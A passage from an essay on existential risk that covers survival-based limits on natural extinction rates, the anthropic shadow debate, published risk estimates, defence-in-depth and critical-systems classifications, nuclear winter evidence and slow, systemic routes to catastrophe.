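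A longer record gives a lower limit, in direct proportion to its length:

| Where the record starts | Years survived | Yearly rate that leaves a one-in-a-million chance of survival | Yearly rate that leaves a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 87,000 |
| Moroccan fossils | 315,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 137,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 43,000 | 1 in 255,000 |
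| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 870,000 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower. The 10% is the chance that humanity would have survived this long if the rate were 1 in 87,000, not the chance that the rate is 1 in 87,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compare it with the chance under a rate of 1 in 100 million, which would have made survival almost certain. Anyone who began with strong reasons to believe the rate was high would need more evidence to change their mind.

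The last row is also less reliable than the others, because the survival of a genus is only indirect evidence about how long one species in it will last. The genus *Homo* has lasted two million years, but every species in it except ours has died out, some probably because of our ancestors.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked their limits against four other kinds of evidence:

- **Other mammals.** The highest of the estimates they cite for typical mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million years of a species' existence, or about 1 in 560,000 per year.
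- **Extinct relatives.** The median hominin species (a member of the human branch of the apes) lasted about 620,000 years according to the fossils, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the record.
- **Known hazards.** Asteroids of at least five kilometres, flood basalts and nearby stellar explosions all occur less often than once in a million years.
- **Mass extinctions.** There have been 18 in the past 541 million years if one includes the smaller ones, or about one every 30 million years.

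The rates for mammals and hominins are close to the strictest limit in the table and well below the 1 in 87,000 limit. Supervolcanoes are harder to reconcile with the limits. If they erupt every 17,000 years, our species has lived through about a dozen such eruptions, so most of them cannot have been very likely to cause our extinction.

### Whether survivors can trust their own record

One objection is that people could only have found a record of survival, because if humanity had died out 100,000 years ago, no one would be here to calculate m. This bias, which arises because only survivors can collect the evidence, is called an observation selection effect.

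*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) uses a simple model to show how the past might look too safe because only survivors can observe it. Imagine 100 planets like the Earth, each with a 50% chance of an eruption on the scale of Toba in some period and a 10% chance that its people survive one. Fifty planets have an eruption, and people survive on five of them. Observers therefore remain on 55 planets, and only five of these, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true chance was 5.5 times as high. If a type of catastrophe left no survivors, no observer would ever find one in their planet's past.

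Ćirković and colleagues call the region of the past that observers could not have seen the "anthropic shadow". They think it may help explain why geologists find no very large, very recent impact craters, since an asteroid 100 kilometres across that hit the Earth in the past million years would have left nobody to find its crater. The effect should be weaker for evidence from beyond Earth. Astronomers can count asteroids through telescopes and estimate how often stars explode by watching other galaxies.

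Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether an effect of this kind could have distorted their limits. They supposed that early humans had to complete some further step, such as inventing writing or science, before they could study their past. If this step happens by chance at a constant rate, the distortion is small even when the step is extremely improbable. The 1 in 87,000 limit rises to about 1 in 53,000, and the 1 in 14,000 limit to about 1 in 12,000.

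In a very dangerous world, only people who developed science early would live to practise it. Suppose extinction typically comes after 1,000 years, while science normally takes a million years to develop. The few who develop science in time will have done so after about 1,000 years on average, so a history of 200,000 years would still be surprising in such a world.

The distortion is severe only if science almost never develops early. In the extreme case, it always takes 200,000 years, so anyone able to ask about extinction risk will find that humanity has survived at least that long, however high the risk was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. Modern behaviour, such as making art and advanced tools, became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but it had appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years earlier. Some groups evidently developed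 much faster than others, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed timetable.

Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that no correction was ever needed. People should base their beliefs on all their evidence, including the fact that they survived, even though they could not have observed their own extinction.

Suppose people have lived through 11 periods and found evidence of one past eruption, which they had a 10% chance of surviving. They compare the theory that the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 11 with the theory that it is 1 in 2.

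Survival through all 11 periods is about 280 times as likely on the first theory as on the second. But given that people survived, finding exactly one eruption is about four times as likely on the second, because survivors of a dangerous world tend to have seen fewer eruptions than usual. Together, these favour the first theory by about 70 to 1, which is exactly the ratio there would be if eruptions were harmless and everyone simply counted them. The factor of 5.5 correctly describes survivors, but using it to correct the record accounts for the number of eruptions they saw and ignores the evidence from their survival.

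Thomas makes the same criticism of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. They take it as given that humans became able to study their past, and then ask what a long history adds. But on their assumptions, humans were more likely to reach that point if the natural risk was low. When this is included, the probability of their evidence under each rate m is the original e^(−mT) multiplied by a number that does not depend on m, so the original limits are unchanged, even if science always takes 200,000 years to develop.

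This seems right to me if one accepts that ordinary reasoning about chance applies to events on which the number of observers depends.

Thomas acknowledges that this premise is disputable, because philosophers disagree about what people should conclude from the bare fact that they exist. The forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow* also concludes that using past frequencies directly is probably fine, though its author admits a high chance of having missed something.

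The dispute matters most for dangers that nobody could survive. One is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower energy state that would destroy everything it reached. Two physicists argued in 1983 that particle accelerators could not set it off, because cosmic rays collide at much higher energies and the Earth has survived. Ćirković and colleagues reply that the Earth's survival is worthless as evidence, since nobody could have seen it end. They prefer a method that Max Tegmark and Bostrom based on the date when the Earth formed. If such destruction were common, observers would mostly live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed rather late. This method puts the rate below one in a billion per year. On Thomas's view, however, the Earth's survival is good evidence.

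### Why the argument does not cover new technologies

The formula works only for risks that have stayed the same or fallen. If the yearly risk varied, the limits apply to its average over the whole period, and a sharp rise in the last century would hardly affect that average.

Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. An annual extinction risk of about 1 in 35 would still leave a 10% chance of surviving that long, so our survival to date is compatible with a risk thousands of times higher than the natural limit. For a pathogen that nobody has yet made, there is no period of past survival from which to estimate a limit.

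Even if natural risk is low, showing that human-caused risk is high requires separate evidence, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues admit that theirs is speculative. They take Kennedy's lower estimate of a one-in-three chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and suppose that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction. The extinction risk that year would then have been 1 in 3,000, more than four times their loosest upper limit on annual natural risk. But the one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, and 1962 was an unusually dangerous year.

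Baum (2022), in *Assessing natural global catastrophic risks*, argues that humanity's deep past gives little insight into the danger of a global catastrophe today, because for most of the past 200,000 years there were no cities or power grids. A solar storm that disabled electricity networks would not have harmed hunter-gatherers, so their survival is no evidence that modern civilisation would survive one. Baum thinks that natural pandemics, asteroids and comets, and space weather could all be large risks, though their size needs more research. Humanity's long survival may therefore be good evidence that natural hazards are unlikely to cause extinction, but it is little evidence about whether they could cause an unrecoverable collapse.

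### Estimates and where they come from

Researchers have mostly had to estimate the total risk by asking people what they think. The 2008 Oxford conference polled its participants. Ord made his own estimates in *The precipice*, using the scientific evidence on each threat and his judgement where it was insufficient. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events over months or a few years. Participants explained their reasoning and tried to persuade each other. Coleman and colleagues surveyed the public.

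| Source | Whose estimate | Outcome | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Median participant | Extinction by 2100 | 19% |
| Ord, 2020 | Ord himself | Existential catastrophe within a century | 1 in 6 |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Median expert | Extinction by 2100 | 6% |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Median superforecaster | Extinction by 2100 | 1% |
| Coleman and colleagues, 2026 | Median American | Extinction this century | 5% |

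The rows do not all measure the same thing. Ord's figure covers more than extinction, so it should be higher than his estimate of extinction alone would be. The agreement between the experts and the American public is not evidence that either is right, because most of the public has never studied the question.

Ord put the total risk from asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars at about 1 in 10,000 over the century. This is close to the strictest upper limit inferred from past survival, which is 1 in 8,700 per century. He put the risk from nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each, engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and AI that does not share human goals at 1 in 10. The last two make up most of his total and have the least historical data behind them.

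The tournament's experts and superforecasters disagreed most about a human-caused threat, AI. The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and months of argument barely brought the two groups closer. Superforecasters have forecast short-range questions well, but nobody has a track record on questions about the end of the century. The experts know more about the threats, but some may have chosen to study them because they already thought them serious.

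AI researchers are divided too. *Extinction of the human species* cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them. Depending on how the question was worded, between 37.8% and 51.4% gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or an equally bad outcome from advanced AI. AI has advanced so much since then that the same people might now answer differently.

Ord reconsidered his estimates in a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, while the evidence on pandemics and AI was mixed. Thorstad has argued that Ord's original figures for climate change and engineered pandemics were too high.

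None of these numbers is a measured frequency, because humanity has never died out. Astronomers can measure the chance of an asteroid impact, but whether it would kill everyone is a matter of judgement. For a new technology, the chance of a disaster is also a matter of judgement. Ord says his figures are meant to give only the right order of magnitude. Bostrom called estimates of 10–20% for the century fairly typical among those who had studied the subject, but added that the most reasonable figure might be substantially higher or lower.

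### Cases that fall on both sides

Some threats need both a natural event and a human contribution. Ćirković and colleagues put new diseases and runaway global warming in an intermediate class for this reason.

A virus that passes from a wild animal to a person has a natural origin, but aircraft can carry it to every continent within days. Bostrom also pointed to crowded cities and the food trade as factors that help disease spread. Ord put "naturally" in quotation marks when he listed "naturally" arising pandemics among the human-caused risks, and he estimated the existential risk from them at about 1 in 10,000. Modern life also provides vaccines and hospitals, so human activity could raise or lower the risk overall.

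The survival limits can partly separate natural risk from the risk people have added. Suppose natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year. The natural part of that risk can hardly be above 1 in 14,000, so modern conditions must have multiplied the risk by at least 14, and they account for at least 13/14 of it. Under the strictest limit, the factor is at least 870. Whenever the total risk is more than twice the natural limit, human changes account for most of it.

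An asteroid impact is a purely natural threat only as long as nobody can move the asteroid. Bostrom thought that people who saw one coming in time would have a good chance of diverting it with a nuclear explosive. If they could have diverted it and failed to, the disaster would be partly a human failure. The same ability could in principle be used to steer a harmless asteroid towards the Earth, and a deliberate collision would be an act of war.

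Even a very small asteroid could matter if someone mistook its explosion for a nuclear attack and retaliated, though nearly all the harm would come from the weapons. In *Uncertain human consequences in asteroid risk analysis and the global catastrophe threshold*, Baum (2018) proposes that policymakers therefore take into account asteroids as small as one metre across, compared with 100 metres for damage to the global environment.

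The same volcanic eruption can do very different amounts of damage. *No Place to Hide* separates a hazard, such as the eruption, from exposure to it and from vulnerability, meaning the conditions that make a society easy to damage. Suppose a supervolcano erupts on average every 17,000 years, which gives a chance of about 1 in 170 per century. Suppose also that hunter-gatherers would always recover, but a society that depends on global food trade would have a 1 in 100 chance of permanent collapse. The existential risk for that society would then be about 1 in 17,000 per century. All of that risk would come from the way people now live, although no one can prevent the eruption.

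*Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* holds that catastrophes are never simply natural, because their effects depend largely on how people prepare and react. This usefully corrects the belief that nothing can be done about a volcano, but it goes too far as a general rule. No preparation available to people 74,000 years ago would have made much difference to the effects of a large enough asteroid impact.

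### Accident and intent

The 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Ćirković, divides threats into three groups. Baum (2009), in *Review of Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković (eds.), Global Catastrophic Risks*, lists them as nature, unintended consequences and hostile acts. Natural threats include asteroids and supervolcanoes. Unintended consequences include infectious disease and AI, and hostile acts include nuclear war and biotechnology.

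Separating accidental from deliberate human-caused threats is useful because they call for different precautions. A laboratory can guard against leaks with better seals and training, but these will not stop an employee who wants to release a virus. Preventing an attack requires considering who can obtain the material and why they might use it. Attackers can also look for ways around a safeguard.

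The classification of particular threats is less convincing. A government could use AI as a weapon, and a laboratory could release an engineered virus by mistake. Climate change is unintended in that nobody burns coal to warm the planet, but people have long known that burning it has this effect. Nuclear war is hostile, but hardly any government that started one would be trying to end humanity, so extinction would be an unintended consequence.

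Bostrom showed how accident and intent can mix within a single system. Engineers could in principle use nuclear technology only in reactors, which cannot destroy the world, but states also built weapons and kept them ready to launch at short notice, which created a risk of accidental war. A state may even deliberately make its own forces harder to control, because an enemy has more to fear from a threat that "leaves something to chance". In the mousepox experiment, by contrast, the accident came first, and the published result became a possible guide for somebody who wanted to do harm.

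The simple division between natural and human-caused threats remains useful for deciding what evidence to trust. If a danger is as old as humanity and modern life has not made it worse, humanity's long survival limits how large the risk can be, even if nobody has identified the danger yet. This limit does not apply to dangers that people have created or increased. The division is less useful for deciding what to do. People can often remove a human-caused threat at its source, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that natural risks may still be worth spending money on if future generations count for enough. Asteroids are among the smallest risks on Ord's list, but they are also one of the few that astronomers know how to look for and might be able to stop.

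## How a disaster starts, spreads and becomes total

Engineers might be able to deflect a large asteroid before it hit the Earth. If they failed, stored food could keep some people alive through the dark years that followed. Both precautions address the same threat but otherwise have little in common, and the food would be just as useful after a volcanic eruption or a nuclear war. Classifying threats by cause does not show this, so two groups of researchers have sorted threats by what could stop them.

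*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) traces a disaster from its beginning to the last death and examines why nothing stops it. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) examines which of the things people depend on would fail, how the failure would spread around the world, and why nobody would prevent it.

### Three layers of defence

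Harmful things happen all the time, but almost none could end humanity. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues attribute this to three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, since people usually avoid or discourage activities that hurt them. Response stops it from reaching a global scale, because people who see great harm try to limit it. Resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone, because people live all over the planet, and some spend months out of contact with everyone else or have several years of food stored.

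A threat has to get through all three layers to cause extinction. It therefore belongs to three classes, one for each layer:

| Layer | Class of threat | How it gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Natural | Nobody causes it |
| Prevention | Unseen | A few people cause it without knowing the danger |
| Prevention | Accident | A few people know the danger but intend no harm |
| Prevention | Malicious | A few people intend the harm |
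| Prevention | Latent | Many people cause it without knowing the danger |
| Prevention | Commons | Many people know the danger and carry on |
| Prevention | Conflict | Many people set out to harm others |
| Response | Large | It is already global when people can first react |
| Response | Leverage | It grows enormously in very few steps |
| Response | Cascading | It grows through many moderate steps |
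| Resilience | Ubiquity | It is everywhere that people could live |
| Resilience | Vector | People carry it wherever they go |
| Resilience | Agency | Somebody deliberately tries to reach everyone |
| Resilience | Habitat | The environment can no longer support human life |
| Resilience | Capability | Society loses an ability it needs in the long run |

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues put the boundary between "few" and "many" people somewhere between 100,000 and a million, though they think most plausible threats fall well to one side of it. The remedy depends on how many people are involved. A laboratory can reduce accidents with safety rules and backup systems, but a commons risk continues until a great many people or governments agree to stop. A threat can change class. Climate change began as a latent risk, because people burned fossil fuels on a large scale for decades before they realised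 that this warmed the planet. It is now mostly a commons risk, but it would still be partly latent if the climate turned out to be far more sensitive than expected.

Leverage often comes from systems designed to concentrate power, such as the chain of command through which a few individuals could start a nuclear war. There are few chances to stop such a disaster, but blocking a single step may be enough. An epidemic cascades, which gives people more chances to respond, but they may miss those chances if the disease spreads unnoticed, moves too fast or destroys the trust they need to cooperate. A disaster can also disable the response to it, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise against keeping the plan for a power cut on a computer.

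Habitat and capability risks need not kill everyone directly. The survivors of a collapse might live on for thousands of years without rebuilding, then die in a later disaster that an advanced civilisation would have avoided. The scheme therefore includes unrecoverable collapse only as a route to extinction, whereas Bostrom and Ord count it as an existential catastrophe in its own right. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes such as a permanent tyranny whose subjects survive also matter, but leave them out of their classification.

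### Multiplying the chances

The chance that a threat causes extinction within some period, such as this century, is:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the threat gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that this catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe then causes extinction. If c is 0.1, g is 0.1 and e is 0.01, the chance of extinction is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

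Halving any of the three factors reduces the total to 1 in 20,000. Subtracting the same amount from different factors has different effects. Reducing c by 0.005, from 0.1 to 0.095, lowers the total by only 5%, while the same reduction in e, from 0.01 to 0.005, halves it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise comparing how many times people could halve each factor rather than how many percentage points they could remove.

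For a large asteroid, g is close to 1, because an impact that does serious damage will probably do it worldwide and there is little anyone could do in the first hours. Money would therefore do more good spent on deflecting asteroids or securing food. When all three layers have a decent chance of stopping a threat, a large enough budget should be split among them, because the cheapest improvements to any one layer soon run out. This advice is based only on the risk of extinction. Anyone who also wants to prevent the billions of deaths that might come before extinction has more reason to favour prevention, since resilience mostly helps after those deaths have happened.

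The formula itself cannot be wrong, because g and e are conditional probabilities. For example, g is the chance of a global catastrophe *given* that a catastrophe has already occurred. People go wrong when they estimate each factor in isolation and then multiply them.

Suppose that there is a 10% chance of a world war during the period. In peacetime c and g are each 0.05 and e is 0.005, but in wartime c and g are each 0.55 and e is 0.055. Averaged over peace and war, the factors are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.01, as before, and their product is 1 in 10,000. The true figure is:

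0.9 × (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.005) + 0.1 × (0.55 × 0.55 × 0.055) ≈ 0.0017

That is about 1 in 600, nearly 17 times as high. The war weakens every layer at once, and a catastrophe that gets past prevention is more likely than not to have happened during the war. The correct value of g is therefore 0.325, not 0.1.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that they have not modelled how the layers affect each other. Travel restrictions during a pandemic, for example, strengthen the response but might slow research on a treatment. One event can also disable a defence against another. Their example is the 1977 collision of two airliners on a runway in Tenerife, the deadliest accident in aviation history. Terrorists had attacked a different airport, and the diverted planes crowded Tenerife's so much that aircraft could no longer use separate routes for taxiing and take-off.

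### Systems, spread and failures

Avin and colleagues cover disasters that could kill a significant part of humanity, whether or not extinction follows. They start from "critical systems", whose disruption beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. They list 45 of these systems in seven groups: physical, biogeochemical, cellular, anatomical, whole organism, ecological and sociotechnological. The later groups depend on the earlier ones. A failure of human cells or organs would kill people directly, while food and health systems matter because they keep the population at its present size and help it recover from shocks.

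The classification's second dimension is how a failure spreads, since a crop failure in one region is not a global catastrophe. Some events are large enough to affect the whole planet, and winds and ocean currents can carry dust or poisons a long way. Harm can also spread through human networks such as air travel and the internet. Viruses, computer worms and some ideas spread by copying themselves. These mechanisms can combine, as when an aircraft carries a bacterium.

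The third dimension is the failure to prevent or limit the harm. It includes mistakes by individuals, problems between people, badly run institutions, and failures beyond any single institution, such as unresolved conflicts between states. Avin and colleagues give the example of the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima in Japan. A tsunami set it off, but the nuclear industry's regulators were also responsible for promoting the industry, which gave them little incentive to be strict.

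To test the classification, Avin and colleagues drew a grid with critical systems along one side and mechanisms of spread along the other. They placed eight scenarios in it:

- an asteroid impact
- a supervolcanic eruption
- a natural pandemic
- the collapse of ecosystems
- a nuclear war
- an engineered pathogen
- the use of advanced AI as a weapon
- the sudden end of a geoengineering scheme that had been holding down global temperatures

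A coloured square means that at least one scenario was likely to undermine that system through that mechanism, and a stronger colour means more scenarios.

An important overlap was in the food supply. An asteroid impact, a supervolcanic eruption and a nuclear war could all block enough sunlight to ruin harvests, so a way to produce food without sunlight would help after any of them. Anyone who weighed its cost against the asteroid risk alone would underestimate its value. A second grid shows what each of six precautions would protect. The precautions are food production without sunlight, asteroid deflection, nuclear disarmament, limits on human contact during a pandemic, stronger digital systems and restrictions on the spread of risky technologies.

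A darker square contains more scenarios, but they may all be improbable, and Avin and colleagues say that priorities must also depend on probability, cost and effectiveness. An empty square might mean that nothing could damage the system in that way, or only that none of the eight chosen scenarios does. Avin and colleagues hope that researchers will search the neglected parts of the grid for unknown dangers, but they do not claim that even a complete search would find them all.

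The grid leaves out the third dimension because it would divide the scenarios too finely, and this is its largest gap. "Natural pandemic" is a single entry, for example, although Avin and colleagues would distinguish an outbreak that followed underinvestment in veterinary surveillance from one that escaped from a laboratory. The missing dimension covers what people could have done differently, so the grid is better at showing what to protect than how to prevent the disaster.

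### A large nuclear war

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe two nuclear wars that lead to extinction by different routes. In the first, a government launches its missiles because a faulty warning system has led it to believe it is under attack, and everyone dies in the nuclear winter that follows. This war starts as an accident, grows through leverage and ends as a habitat risk. In the second, a conventional war escalates until the combatants use nuclear weapons. Some people survive, but civilisation never recovers and a later disaster kills them. This war starts as a conflict, also grows through leverage, and ends as a capability risk. More reliable sensors might prevent the first war but would do little to prevent the second.

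On Avin and colleagues' grid, a war that causes a nuclear winter disrupts the climate and the food supply, and its smoke spreads through the atmosphere. Their missing dimension is needed to distinguish a false alarm, where equipment and the checks on it fail, from escalation, which is a failure between states.

Nuclear explosions over cities and industrial areas would start enormous fires. Rain and settling would remove most of the smoke in the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but some smoke might reach the stratosphere, the layer above the clouds, where no rain would wash it out. Soot there absorbs sunlight and heats the surrounding air, which lifts the soot higher. It could spread around the globe and reduce the sunlight reaching the ground for years. Strictly, a nuclear winter is a cooling so severe that summer becomes as cold as winter, but *Public health and nuclear winter* uses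 a common wider definition that includes milder cooling, reduced rainfall and damage to the ozone layer.

The United States Congress requested a new review of the evidence, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). Modellers have often studied a regional war that puts five million tonnes of black carbon, the dark component of soot, into the upper atmosphere. The National Academies conclude from several models that about 70% of it would still be there in the second year, and that the world would cool by about 1.4°C at most.

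The regions that grow most of the world's grain would cool much more than the global average. In one simulation of this case, land in the northern middle and high latitudes cooled by 1.5–5°C in summer and 2–8°C in winter. The cooling would begin within weeks or months and be deepest two to four years after the war, because the oceans lose heat slowly.

Each million tonnes of soot adds about 0.27°C of cooling when the total is small, but the effect shrinks as the total grows, because once smoke has blocked most of the sunlight, extra smoke has little left to block. The curve that the National Academies fitted to the simulations levels off at around 10°C. At the initial rate, 150 million tonnes, a figure that modellers use for a global nuclear war, would cool the world by about 40°C. Cooling of 10°C would still be catastrophic, but the estimates for the largest wars come mostly from one set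 of simulations with one climate model.

Soot also heats the stratosphere in ways that destroy ozone, which shields the surface from ultraviolet light. One study that the National Academies cite estimated that the world would lose 25% of its ozone after the regional war and up to 75% after the global one.

### How much soot, and for how long

Scientists understand how the climate would respond to a given amount of soot better than they understand how a nuclear war would produce it. Many older studies assumed a war with tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, more than exist today. The largest of the four scenarios that the National Academies propose for future modelling has 2,000 warheads. Nobody has good data on how much material in a modern city would burn, or whether separate fires would merge into a firestorm powerful enough to lift smoke into the stratosphere. In a 2018 simulation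 by Jon Reisner and colleagues, which assumed less burnable material than earlier work, only about 0.8 million tonnes of soot reached the stratosphere, and the cooling was considerably weaker.

Models also differ on how long the soot would last, even when they start with the same five million tonnes. Soot in the stratosphere takes two to three years to fall to about 37% of its original amount in one model, and about eight years in another. If it declines by the same proportion each year, about 14% would remain after five years in the first model (assuming two and a half years) and 54% in the second, which could mean several more bad harvests.

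The Australian wildfires of 2019–20 were a partial test, because they put about a million tonnes of smoke into the stratosphere. Some of it rose by itself, as the theory predicts. But most stayed below 22 kilometres and warmed the air there by less than 4°C, while simulations with pure black carbon had produced local warming of around 80°C much higher up. Only about 2.5% of the wildfire smoke was black carbon. Smoke from burning cities might be darker, so this does not refute the higher estimates, but it is a good reason to doubt simulations that treat all the smoke as black carbon. The fires also destroyed 3–5% of the ozone over the southern middle latitudes, through chemical reactions that the nuclear war models had left out.

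Other omissions suggest that the total harm could exceed the usual estimates. The National Academies' review excluded radioactive fallout because it was outside the committee's remit. A chapter from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory argues that official assessments have tended to underestimate the physical consequences of nuclear war, and that nobody will be able to assess all of those consequences together in the foreseeable future.

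### Whether anyone would survive

Even on the higher estimates of the death toll, billions of people would survive and need food. *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade* uses earlier estimates that New Zealand's crop yields would be about 92% of normal with five million tonnes of soot and 39% with 150 million. (The paper lists the two yields in the opposite order, which must be a mistake, since more soot means less sunlight.) A yield of 39% would be a disaster for most countries, but New Zealand normally exports much of its food.

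Survival then depends partly on what else stops working. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, also about New Zealand, assumes that all of the country's trade ends. *No Place to Hide* finds no place that is resilient to every global catastrophe. It finds Australia resilient to the widest range, but Australia would still need trade and cooperation with other countries. Isolated islands and countries that grow their own food tend to do well, though these features help more in some disasters than in others.

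People could also prepare foods that need little sunlight. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* plans diets for the case with 150 million tonnes of soot, but notes that the results depend on how much industry, energy supply and international trade survive. A nuclear war would damage all three, weakening resilience just when it was needed. An estimate of e based on a well-supplied peacetime world would therefore be too low.

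The National Academies did not estimate the outcome of any particular war, because uncertainty builds up at every step from the launch of weapons to the effects on harvests. The steps that depend on human decisions are among the least certain. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues supposed that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, which in effect sets g × e at 0.001. Better measurements of soot would help to test that figure, but they could not show whether survivors would share food, fight over it or rebuild.

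### An engineered pandemic

If terrorists released a virus that eventually killed everyone, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would class the disaster as malicious, cascading and vector. If the same virus escaped from a laboratory instead, only the first class would change, from malicious to accident.

Response matters more for a pandemic than for an asteroid. If cases double every three days, a response that begins 30 days earlier faces about a thousandth as many cases, because ten doublings increase them 1,024-fold. Someone designing a virus to defeat the response might choose a long incubation period, so that it spread widely before anyone noticed it. But to cause extinction directly, the virus would also have to reach submarine crews, people in shelters and groups with almost no outside contact. Some researchers have proposed permanently staffed underground refuges for this reason. The philosopher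 Nick Beckstead has argued that these would add little, given how many isolated people there already are.

On the grid, an engineered pathogen attacks the human body and spreads as a replicator through transport networks. A natural pandemic does much the same, and the same hospitals, tests and limits on contact would help against both. Avin and colleagues' third dimension would separate them again, since for an accidental release it could include a careless researcher, an institution with too few staff or the wrong incentives, and weak international monitoring.

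### Beyond a list of causes

A list of causes has one entry for nuclear war and one for engineered pandemics. The three layers divide these entries further, because accidental and deliberate wars need different kinds of prevention, and a disease that kills quickly needs a different response from one that spreads unseen. The layers also make it harder to assume that a frightening cause is likely to lead to extinction. A disaster can be likely to start but very unlikely to kill everyone, and a person who gives a single probability for "nuclear war" may not have decided whether they mean the chance that a war starts or the chance that it kills everyone.

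Avin and colleagues' grid does nearly the opposite, by grouping threats that a list keeps apart. Its most useful result is that an asteroid, a volcano and a war could all starve people in the same way, which is easy to miss if astronomers, geologists and military planners each study their own threat. The layers seem more useful for deciding how to prevent a particular disaster, while the grid is better for finding precautions that work against several at once.

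Both schemes work best for a disaster with a recognisable beginning. They suit capability risks less well, because a society might take centuries to lose its ability to adapt, with no single event to prevent.

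## Slow, combined and systemic routes to catastrophe

Lists of existential risks mostly name sudden events, such as an asteroid impact, a war or a disease outbreak. Research on past civilisations, however, suggests that a society weakens slowly, for several connected reasons, until even a small shock can bring it down. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2018) argues that humanity could end in the same way, and that researchers who look only for spectacular causes may miss this danger.

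They accept Bostrom's description of the outcome to avoid, and object only to the narrow range of routes researchers have studied. An event that can kill everyone is sufficient for an existential catastrophe but not necessary, and blocking one route achieves little if the others stay open. A simple technical remedy may even do harm. For example, a government that has paid for faster vaccine production might think it has dealt with pandemics, and then delay harder, more expensive reforms.

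### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Liu and colleagues take their main tool from the study of ordinary disasters:

Risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

*No Place to Hide* draws the same distinction for a volcanic eruption. Exposure is the people, buildings and supplies that a hazard can reach, and vulnerability is how easily the hazard damages them. An earthquake under an empty desert harms nobody because nothing is exposed. Most people would survive the same earthquake in a city built to withstand shaking, but it could kill tens of thousands in an equally large city of unreinforced brick.

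The world's dependence on a few staple crops is a vulnerability of this kind on a global scale. Suppose a new disease destroys one species of grain everywhere. A list of hazards would have the same entry for the disease however much the world relied on that grain, but the effects would differ. If the grain supplies 5% of the world's food and farmers can quickly plant something else, prices stay high for a few years. If it supplies half and little food is stored, billions of people go hungry, and the governments that should organise the replacement may fall.

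The formula is useful because reducing any one of the three factors reduces the risk, though it is not meant for exact calculation, since vulnerability has no unit of measurement. Liu and colleagues make an exception for overwhelming hazards, such as a physics experiment that made this region of space uninhabitable. No society could survive that, so the only defence would be prevention.

They also sort vulnerabilities by how people came to have them. Some, such as the need for food and air, are part of being human, and laws can't remove them. Others result from omission, like the lack of a warning system for supervolcanoes, or from negligence, like an electricity grid so centralised that a solar storm could disable all of it. States keep some vulnerabilities on purpose, for example by holding missiles ready to launch on a warning to make their threats more convincing. Laws could change a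 launch policy like this or the design of a grid.

### Risk factors

Ord addresses part of this problem with what he calls risk factors. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) describes a risk factor as a situation or event that may not be an existential risk itself, but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or weakens people's ability to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers. Humanity could survive such a war with its prospects intact, but the war might push the countries involved to use nuclear or biological weapons, or to fund the development of worse ones.

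The size of a risk factor can be written as:

P(war) × [P(catastrophe if there is a war) − P(catastrophe if there is not)]

Suppose there is a 30% chance of a great-power war this century, and that the total existential risk is 10% with a war and 5% without one. The possibility of war then adds 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 percentage points. These numbers are invented, but they show how a risk factor could add more existential risk than many of the threats usually listed. Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war itself at only 0.1%.

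The difference in brackets should include only the risk that the war would cause, because a world in which great powers go to war may also be more dangerous for other reasons. The 1.5 points also cannot be added to a list of separate risks, because that would count some catastrophes twice. For example, the estimate for engineered pandemics would already include one caused by a virus that a country released during the war.

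Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that the AI systems of 2022 were already risk factors, although they were not as intelligent as people. For example, a belief that the United States and China are racing to lead in AI could discourage the two countries from cooperating and cause both to neglect safety, even if none of their systems could threaten humanity directly. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen trace such causal paths but do not estimate how much risk each one adds.

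### What arises inside the global system

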